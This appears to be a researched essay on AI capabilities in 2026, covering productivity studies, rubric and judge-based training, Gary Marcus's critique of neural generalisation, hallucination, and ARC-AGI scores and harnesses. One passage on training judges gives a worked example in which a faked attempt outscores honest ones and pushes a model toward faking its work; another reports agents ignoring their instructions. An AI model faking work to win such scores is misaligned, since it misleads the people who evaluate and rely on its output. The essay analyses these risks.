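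Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. However, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about the engineering wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix, so the results did not simply match what the team expected. The study especially supports the weak thesis because the same agents succeeded at the parts of a project that they could check and failed at the parts that needed judgment.

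### From more code to finished software

If AI speeds up only some parts of a job, the rest can limit how much more gets finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Commits, which are saved changes to a program, rose by 40 per cent with AI that completes lines of code, by 140 per cent once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180 per cent with agents that work on their own. Projects increased by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches. Four app marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, but people did not use apps more overall.

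Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and zero would mean not at all. A standard formula with that elasticity is

Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3),

where Y is output, A is AI effort and H is human effort. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25, and the equal weights are only for illustration. If A and H both start at 1 and A rises by 180 per cent, output rises by about 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent. To get much more, people would have to speed up their part of the work or hand some of it over to AI.

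Reviewing code is one such bottleneck. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but other changes at the company explain part of that rise. He, Agarwal and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowed for trends that affected everyone, and estimated the gain from AI at 46 per cent.

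Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers covered 84 per cent by the end. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly. But that measure misses slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain, and nobody measured what the extra code was worth to the company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, in 278,790 review conversations elsewhere, human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code than on code written by people.

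People can misjudge how much AI helps them with their own work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. That trial is now mainly of historical interest. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too low. METR called the new data unreliable, but thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before.

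### Training models on work that needs judgment

Where no automatic check exists, developers use substitutes such as a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. A rubric for the range of pans might give points for naming the pans to drop, using the cost figures correctly and keeping the promise to the supplier. A second model, called a judge, reads each attempt and awards the points, and training then proceeds as it would with an automatic check. This method specifies only the parts of the task that someone thought of in advance, so an excellent idea that isn't on the list earns no points.

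Developers can also build simulated workplaces with imitation email, files and accounts, where other models play customers or colleagues. A program or a judge scores the final result, for example whether the right customer got a refund. An agent can practise long jobs this way and see the consequences of its decisions within minutes. But it learns to deal with simulated customers, who may be more patient or more predictable than real ones.

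Automated judges can also be wrong. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an agent that opened the submitted files and decided whether a client would accept them. The Center adjusted this judge until its acceptance rate for older models matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3 per cent. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 and 8.3 per cent. In one project, a client wanted a bathroom redesign with realistic images. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator and supplied a crude 3D model that did not match it. To catch this mismatch, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D model, and current agents are often poor at operating such software.

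Generous scoring does less harm in training than in testing. The training procedure described earlier subtracts the group's average, so a judge that adds two points to every attempt changes nothing. The Center's judge also ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did. A judge does harm in training when it scores a worse attempt above a better one. Suppose seven honest attempts score 4 out of 10 each and a faked one scores 8. The average is 4.5, so the faked attempt gets +3.5 and each honest one gets −0.5, which makes the model more likely to fake its work.

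How far training can spread beyond checkable tasks therefore depends largely on how good model judges become. METR suggested in 2025 that if these judges can give useful scores on subjective goals, the difference between test results and human opinion is less likely to be a lasting barrier. In the reviews that Kirgis and colleagues collected, the built-in reviewer repeatedly rejected two bad papers. This is only mildly encouraging, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

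### Learning on the job

Even perfect judges of models' work would not give the models a lasting memory of it. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning in that year's models was a major obstacle to using AI at work. He wrote that people become valuable over months as they build up context and learn from their failures. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint about the 2025 models on Patel's podcast that October, and expected that fixing this and the other weaknesses of agents would take about a decade.

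One reply is that a model may be able to learn without changing its network. Models can already pick up a new format or rule from the text in front of them. A harness could supply a long record of earlier work each time, or let the model keep notes and look them up. This might be enough if most of what a new employee learns in the first year would fit into a few hundred pages. Patel considered this but doubted that a written summary could preserve what people learn from experience, at least outside programming.

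Two results from 2026 support his doubts so far. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Ou and Burnham at Epoch AI, in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept notes on the lessons they drew from a complex board game but played no better after 30 trials. In the research study itself, the agents acknowledged their instructions early on and later ignored them. When an agent's record grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter summary, and Kirgis and colleagues think the instructions lost their effect at this step. Still, developers can train agents to choose what to write down, so these failures do not rule out notes as a solution.

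### Is the gap closing?

AI is getting better at work that people have to judge. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent between October 2025 and July 2026, or from 6 successful projects out of 240 to 38, which is too large a change to be chance. Better models explain only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety also used stronger harnesses in the later tests, including a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision, and allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 on each project, three times the usual limit. The best model went from failing nearly all the projects to failing about five in six, a smaller improvement than "sixfold" suggests because the first score was so close to zero.

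The best evidence on whether AI's performance on work without a clear measure of success is catching up with its performance on checkable tasks comes from METR's study with maintainers, because the same repairs received both kinds of score. The share that maintainers would accept rose overall, though not with every new model, and it rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. METR treats this as only weak evidence that the gap was widening. The standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. These figures are compatible with a gap that is growing, steady or shrinking, and they cover models only up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

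In its March 2025 paper on time horizons, METR rated tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. None of the tasks had more than half of the 16 features, so even the messier ones were cleaner than the work in most jobs.

AI has therefore kept improving on human-judged work, contrary to the strong thesis, but there is no good evidence that it is catching up with its progress on checkable work. If both keep improving at a similar pace, AI would broaden gradually, first mastering the checkable parts of jobs and later taking on more of the jobs that people can brief clearly and grade. The trend for work in which the agent must also decide what to attempt is still unknown, because results on the two research questions exist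 for only one point in time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

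## Gary Marcus's argument that current systems do not generalise reliably

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AI is uneven because neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on cases that do not, whether or not anyone can check the answers. His theory and Wei's law often agree. But if Marcus is right, AI should also struggle with checkable tasks that are unlike anything in its training data, and do well at familiar work that no program can score. The office documents in GDPval fit his theory better than Wei's, because people have to judge them but the training data presumably contain many similar ones.

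Marcus's argument starts from the idea that a neural network approximates the statistics of the examples it has seen. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) distinguished interpolation, or filling in answers between known examples, from extrapolation, or going beyond them, and argued that networks need test cases similar to their training data to do well. More data lets a network handle more cases, but the failure remains for cases the data don't cover. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) therefore called for systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and an internal model of the world. A symbol works like x in algebra, where the rule x + 0 = x holds for every number, including ones nobody has tried. An internal model tracks what exists and where things stand, and the system updates it as events happen.

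### A network that cannot copy odd numbers

Marcus's simplest example, from 1998, is a network trained to copy binary numbers. It is a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which each layer passes signals forward to the next. After training on 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, it can copy new numbers such as 1110 and 0110. But when given 1111, it typically returns 1110. All the training numbers were even, so the last digit was always 0, and the network keeps producing a 0 there. People see from the same four examples that they should just copy the number.

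The usual training rule explains the mistake. After each example, it changes the strength, or weight, of a connection by

Δw = −η · δ · x,

where x is the signal entering the connection, δ measures how the receiving unit affected the error, and η is a small step size. For the last digit, x is 0 in every example, so Δw is also 0, and training never adjusts the weights that carry this digit into the network. The unit that produces the last output digit has its own weights, so it does not pick up the copying that the other three output units have learned. It learns only to stay at 0.

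In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus conjectured that the simple recurrent networks of the time, which read a sentence one word at a time, would have trouble extending grammatical structure to unfamiliar sentences. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested newer recurrent networks in 2017. The networks did well when the test differed only slightly from training, but the paper reported that they "fail spectacularly" when they have to combine familiar parts systematically in new ways.

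Marcus's 2018 paper gives other examples from that period. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of 16 question-answering models from 75 to 36 per cent. A system that had learned the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. By 2020 Marcus was criticising GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When given a problem in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-2 put the new total at seventeen instead of seven. It had produced a number, as the problem required, but had not tracked how many frogs were on the log. He predicted that systems without structured internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2".

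### Whether the failures persist

The multilayer perceptron still fails for the same reason, but late-2026 language models are very unlikely to share its problem with odd numbers. They have a different design, and their training data include odd numbers. A model that misplaced symbols could not have translated a 500,000-line program or written proofs that Lean accepts. The frog sum is far easier than the mathematics these models now get right.

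Another of his complaints from 2018 no longer holds. Marcus wrote that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, had no mechanism for learning an abstract idea from a definition. His example was a "schmister", a sister over 10 and under 21. A person who hears this definition once can say whether a friend has a schmister, and language models now can too. Marcus wrote only that deep learning "currently" lacked this ability, so this was not a failed prediction. But the ability came from larger and better-designed networks, without the separate symbolic part that he considered necessary.

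One reply to Marcus is therefore that very broad training may leave few cases uncovered. A few odd numbers in the training set would have fixed the perceptron's error, and training on most of the world's writing and millions of checked problems might likewise prevent errors in most work. Marcus's answer in 2020 was that the real world keeps producing one-off problems, such as the air-filter repair that the crew of Apollo 13 had to improvise. If one decision in a hundred is unlike anything in training, someone who makes 200 decisions a year about the range of pans will face about two such decisions. How serious a mistake would be depends on whether it concerns the colour of a handle or the contract with the main supplier.

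Models also solve problems that nobody had solved before. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote, in a note that Willison (2026) quotes, that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. The model cannot have recalled the solution, because nobody had found one. However, an unsolved problem may resemble many solved ones, so such a success shows extrapolation only if the solution needed an unfamiliar method.

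Some of Marcus's more recent examples are harder to assess. In summer 2025 he wrote that language models often failed at telling the time, counting letters, comparing decimals and following the rules of chess. He repeated this list in 2026, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, without testing newer models. R&D World reports that in an October 2025 talk he mentioned pictures with five hands where the user had asked for three. Individual mistakes show that a system can fail, but not how often it does. To find out whether the problem is shrinking, someone would have to give successive models the same few hundred clocks and chess positions.

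### Invented facts

Marcus's most important test of reliability is whether a model makes up facts, often called hallucination. A language model produces likely text, and likely text can be false. A lawyer who asks for a precedent may get a convincing case name, court and date for a case that never happened. Because the task is ordinary, this error is a bigger problem for users than a failure on a strange puzzle. Huxiu's *盖瑞·马库斯：生成式AI的12个迫在眉睫的威胁及其监管困境* (2026), an account of Marcus's book on the dangers of AI, adds that the models are right often enough for people to stop checking.

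The book cites a Stanford study from January 2024 that found hallucination rates of 69 to 88 per cent on legal questions. The models it tested are now several generations old. In summer 2025 Marcus pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which is now also old, invented facts more often than its predecessor. This suggests that better reasoning does not automatically make a model more truthful.

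In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) still calls current systems unreliable but gives no error rate. He relies on studies that found poor financial returns from AI, and says models remain bad at following instructions. Financial returns are a poor substitute for an error rate, because a company can lose money on an accurate system.

Other recent evidence is mixed. Mollick found no major factual errors in his literature website, while OpenAI withdrew or revised about 2 per cent of its October manuscripts. Neither result shows how often models invent facts when answering everyday questions. To measure that, researchers would need to give old and new models the same questions, with and without web search, and count right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" responses separately.

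Training may discourage models from admitting ignorance. According to ephektikoi's *Built-In Error*, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that standard training and scoring reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of guessing a date correctly would average 0.2 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so "I don't know", which still scores 0, is the better answer.

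On this account, developers can reduce invented facts by changing how they score answers. That works only if a model can make usable estimates of how likely it is to be right, and Marcus argued in a 2025 blog essay that models have no serious ability to do this. The essay also cites a 2024 argument by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli that any model of this general type must give false outputs on some inputs. Their argument does not establish how common those inputs are, which is what a user needs to know.

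### The 2026 dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that some AI systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports. Part of their case is that people count as generally intelligent without being perfect, so a fair test should not demand perfection of a machine. They also accused sceptics of changing the standard, and wrote that hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" amount to dogma.

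Marcus replied in the same journal with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. Besides the complaint about benchmarks, they argued that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and often reached the same verdict using different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give firm answers. Marcus and his co-authors also cite a study in which medical models stayed accurate even with key inputs missing, but became unstable after small changes to the cases.

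The medical result is good evidence for Marcus, because a model that gets the right diagnosis without the information it should need is probably relying on some other pattern. The general point about different processes is weaker, because a difference in process helps with forecasting only if it eventually leads to different results, as overconfidence does. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the dispute to functionalism, a theory of mind that emphasises what a system does over what it consists of. People could still disagree about that theory in 2036 even if they agreed on everything AI could do.

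The charge that Marcus has retreated applies more to his examples than to his theory. He has moved from binary numbers to frogs to chess as networks improved, but he has explained their failures the same way since 1998. Still, each failure that is fixed makes it less likely that the next one is permanent.

### Hybrid systems

Marcus responds to the repairs by arguing that AI improved largely because developers added ordinary programs to their networks, as he had recommended. Researchers call these combinations neurosymbolic, or hybrid. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its harness, which runs to more than 500,000 lines. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus singled out a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, where fixed rules decide what happens next. He concluded that Claude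 Code is better because it is a hybrid, not because of scaling, the practice of using more data and computing power. He also counts AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve and any model that runs code as hybrids. In May Marcus (2026) called Claude Code's success "complete vindication".

Fixed rules do give guarantees that a network cannot. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that in 2024 OpenAI wanted a model to answer in an exact format. With training alone, the model scored 93 per cent on the company's test, and a programmed rule that blocked any output that broke the format raised the score to 100. Similarly, a refund assistant may ignore a written instruction not to pay more than $500, but it cannot exceed a limit set in the program that makes the payment.

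But the length of the code does not show how much of Claude Code's ability comes from it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes instructions and code that each new model makes unnecessary. Apart from the visual interface, most of what remains deals with security, permissions and automatic checks. The models themselves have also improved. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, rose from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent in eight months with the same minimal harness.

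Claude Code is also only part of what Marcus asked for. His 2020 programme called for a hybrid design, a large store of explicit knowledge, reasoning over that knowledge, and internal models of the world. He says the first has arrived and the others will follow. In the expert systems of the 1980s, the rules contained the specialist's knowledge. In Claude Code, as Infobae points out, the network supplies the knowledge, while the harness handles permissions, tools and memory and contains no knowledge of the subject. This supports the view that networks work better alongside ordinary programs, but not the view that knowledge and reasoning need explicit symbols. Marcus calls the additions patches and wants to start from scratch.

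The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has led to the same disagreement. Early reports conflicted about whether the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians then ran several proof checkers on the 17 million lines of Lean code and found every step valid. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But he stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that the proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that has no equivalent in medicine or business. He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess.

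Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue goes too far, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and take on freelance projects. His remark that the 250,000-page proof was hardly elegant was also soon out of date. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude within days to shorten the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Marcus is more convincing on how far the skill will spread. *Understanding AI* also accepts that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

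The content of the proof may be more informative than its length. In March 2026 Terence Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Marcus wrote on 22 November that he had not heard of any new technique or concept in the proof. If mathematicians find one there that came from Claude, the comparison with brute-force chess will be hard to defend.

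### What would refute him

If Marcus credits the symbols whenever a hybrid system succeeds and blames the neural network whenever it fails, no result can count against his theory. This is a risk because almost any system could be called a hybrid. Nearly all serious AI products now run code, and even a network that works alone may have learned from answers that a program checked.

A fair test of Marcus's theory would use a network with no code execution, search or proof checker. Researchers would write tasks after its training had ended, making some less familiar than others but no harder for people. If the model made no more mistakes on the unfamiliar tasks than on the familiar ones across many subjects, Marcus would be wrong about what networks can learn. If the unfamiliar tasks remained much harder for several generations of models, he would probably be right. OpenAI's Olympiad proofs from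 2025 count slightly against him, but they cover one subject and a familiar style of problem.

Whether a system is a hybrid matters less for the question about 2036. A model with a standard harness might learn one unfamiliar job after another without anyone writing new rules for each. It would be generally intelligent in the sense that matters to an employer, though Marcus could still say that it needed symbols. Success on tasks that both sides had agreed on beforehand would count against his doubts about current systems. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on ten such tasks.

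### His record

The title of Marcus's March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was wrong if it meant that progress was about to stall. The essay's narrower claim, that scaling was not a law of nature and would not solve the core problems, is still open. Developers have since added reinforcement learning with automatic checks, longer reasoning and better harnesses, so more pretraining was not the whole answer. But reinforcement learning still trains a network, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the amount of training.

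Marcus also predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint. According to R&D World, it met with considerable backlash when OpenAI released it in 2025. But it still scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ability profile.

In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him to a bet in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus would have won easily, since the best agents were still failing nearly all of the Remote Labor Index's projects in late 2025. But Musk's forecast was extreme, and many people who expect AGI around 2030 would have bet against it too.

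Marcus's 2024 prediction that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields has held up well. It is consistent with Wei's law and with the slower progress on work that people have to judge. His summer 2025 comments on science soon looked too pessimistic. He saw no evidence that language models could outcompete human scientists and technologists except in menial work, such as completing lines of code. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that by October 2026 OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Marcus also thought it beyond belief that all the weaknesses on his list would disappear within 24 to 36 months. That period runs until summer 2028, so the claim is still undecided.

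Some of Marcus's best-known warnings are about money. In August 2023 he suggested that generative AI might turn out to be a dud, and soon afterwards he predicted price wars and thin profits because every company was following the same recipe. In November 2026 he claimed that he had been largely right, but admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He also reported that Anthropic's likely valuation had fallen from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. If so, investors had become less optimistic but still thought the company was very valuable. A market crash would also be weak evidence about generalisation, because investors can put too much money into a useful technology.

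Marcus doubts current systems but still worries about AI. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 he argued that self-regulation by AI companies was not enough. He also does not rule out general intelligence by 2036. Earlier in 2026 he wrote that society should work much harder on AI safety, because even 10 to 20 years would not be a long time to prepare.

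## ARC-AGI, a test of learning unfamiliar tasks

Marcus and his critics disagree about how well AI handles cases unlike its training data. Most benchmarks do not measure this. The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) to do so. Its puzzles and games need no special knowledge, but the solver has to work out the rules of each one. In March 2026 the best AI scored 0.5 per cent on the newest version. In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness.

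### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that AI researchers were testing skill when they should have been testing how efficiently a system acquires it. If developers know the task in advance, they can make a system good at it by building in knowledge or by training on huge amounts of data. A chess program made this way may play superbly but be unable to learn draughts.

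Suppose two managers run a range of cookware equally well. One had sold cookware for twenty years, while the other came from a bank and took three months to learn the trade. They would score the same on a test of skill. By Chollet's definition, the banker showed more intelligence because she reached that skill with much less relevant knowledge and experience.

With slightly simplified symbols, his formula is

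I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E)].

Here θ is the skill that the task requires and ω is how much people value that skill. The sum runs over every course of training C that brings the system up to that skill, and p(C) is the probability of each course. P is the system's priors, the relevant information it starts with, and E is its experience, the relevant new information it receives during training. G is generalisation difficulty, a number from 0 to 1.

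G measures how far the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees in training that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but in the test −0.1 is also true. A learner that remembered both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got this right. When the simplest training rule also works in the test, G is 0, and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence, however well the system performs.

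Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task where G is 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. The second needs experience of 1.0, so its ratio is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. A developer who builds most of the solution into the system raises P and lowers G, since less is left to generalise.

Chollet defines G, P and E by the length of the shortest program that would do a given job, so his formula gives no usable scores, for the same reason that Legg and Hutter's gives none. It also leaves out computing power, time and energy, although he says researchers could add them. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he ties intelligence to the tasks that matter to people, and he treats generality as a matter of degree.

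He does not claim that this is the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. The definition is useful for a forecast about 2036 because efficient learning separates general intelligence from a gradual broadening of skills.

### From grid puzzles to games

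A fair test of learning has to limit what the solver can know beforehand. ARC-AGI therefore relies only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes have an inside and an outside. It uses no words or cultural symbols.

Version 1 of ARC-AGI, from 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. In one possible puzzle, the first pair shows a green outline of a square being filled with yellow. The rule could be "fill every shape with yellow". The next pair has two outlines, and only the one without a gap is filled, so the rule must apply only to closed shapes. In the last pair, a red outline is also filled with yellow, so the colour of the outline does not matter. The solver then gets a grid with four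 outlines, two of them broken, and fills the other two. A program can check the answer, but the next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering this one should not help.

ARC Prize (2025), the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released version 2 that March. Version 2 still uses grids, but each puzzle combines several rules. In the example above, a key in the corner might now show the fill colour for shapes containing one, two or three dots. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve a version 2 puzzle.

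Version 3 replaced the puzzles with 135 games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's launch paper. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

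Version 3 is a little like ill-specified work because its goals are hidden, but the designers fixed each goal in advance, and the game shows when a level is complete.

### Scoring against people

The score for version 3 depends on how many moves a system makes compared with people playing for the first time. If people need h moves for a level and the AI needs a moves, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level. When people need 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Only moves in the game count, so time spent thinking between them does not affect the score. Using fewer moves than people earns a small bonus, which can make up for levels that took more moves than people needed, but not for unfinished ones.

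Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. A system that finishes the first three levels, using twice as many moves as people, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 0.25, or 10 per cent. A newer model that finishes the same three levels in half as many moves scores 40 per cent, although it still cannot finish level four. The scoring rule can therefore make a moderate improvement look large.

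ARC Prize claims that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that each game can be solved by some people at the first attempt, but a typical person may not finish them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The human figure for each level is roughly the median among those who completed it.

### The scores and the two harnesses

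Progress on the grid puzzles was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of version 1 by trying huge numbers of small programs. According to the launch paper, language models that answer without working through a problem first still did badly on version 1 in March 2026, and the breakthrough came from OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. On version 2, o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and the best verified score had reached 92.5 per cent by July 2026.

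Scores on version 3 of ARC-AGI rose within months. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5 per cent before GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July. The table shows the main results from 2026.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
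| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

By November the best score on the Standard harness had risen to 81.2 per cent.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves and discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and, when the record grows too long, replaces older parts with a summary, a process developers call compaction.

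OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent with these two features switched on, compared with its official score of 7.8 per cent. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a tripling, so the two scores may not cover the same games.

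Only the Standard harness gives a like-for-like comparison between companies, because it treats every model the same way. The Provider Adapter uses features that each company designed for its own models. After Astra's release, many people compared its score of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses and that TNW had published the comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol.

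For comparing a model with people, though, the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Oddly, on the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with its reasoning setting at "none" but only 17.5 per cent at "low", possibly because a model without hidden reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which this harness keeps.

### How much the harness explains

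The harness made a large difference to Astra's score. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness. But the rise in the best score under the minimal set-up, from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months, came from the models rather than the harness.

Harnesses also differ in what they supply. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one for a few public games, using strategies that people had worked out for those games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but the score on another game stayed at 0. The Provider Adapter supplies memory instead. Chollet accepts general settings that are available to any customer and were not made for ARC-AGI-3, but he rules out harnesses with built-in knowledge of the benchmark.

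ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning entry in its 2026 contest did best with all its extra components switched off. Its author also found that results on the public games did not predict the official score well. Papers on agent design such as *Schema* (2026) and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) have to use the 25 public games because ARC Prize keeps the others private, so their scores are weaker evidence of how well agents would do on new games.

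### Whether developers trained for the test

A developer can prepare a model for this kind of puzzle without seeing the private ones, by having the model invent thousands of similar puzzles and training it on them with verifiable rewards. After enough of these, the model will have practised something close to almost anything in the test.

ARC Prize believes that this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This matches the benchmark's colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The model's training data evidently included a good deal of ARC-AGI material. The foundation therefore made the private games in version 3 harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

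The best evidence on version 3 comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, scored about twenty times as high as Opus 4.8 on that test. On Witness it gained far less and roughly tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

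Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though he cannot tell what data Anthropic used. Marcus's theory would also predict it. But Witness is one person's benchmark, and a smaller gain on it may partly reflect a different scoring rule, since ARC-AGI-3 squares its efficiency measure. The comparison also predates Astra, so it cannot show whether Astra's much higher score carries over to other new games.

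### Evidence of general learning

Astra's play suggests that it learns the rules of each game. It tracks objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test where it could write and run code, it wrote one program each for navigation, combat and the patrols in the maze game. It then wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on screen, which a system repeating memorised moves would not need.

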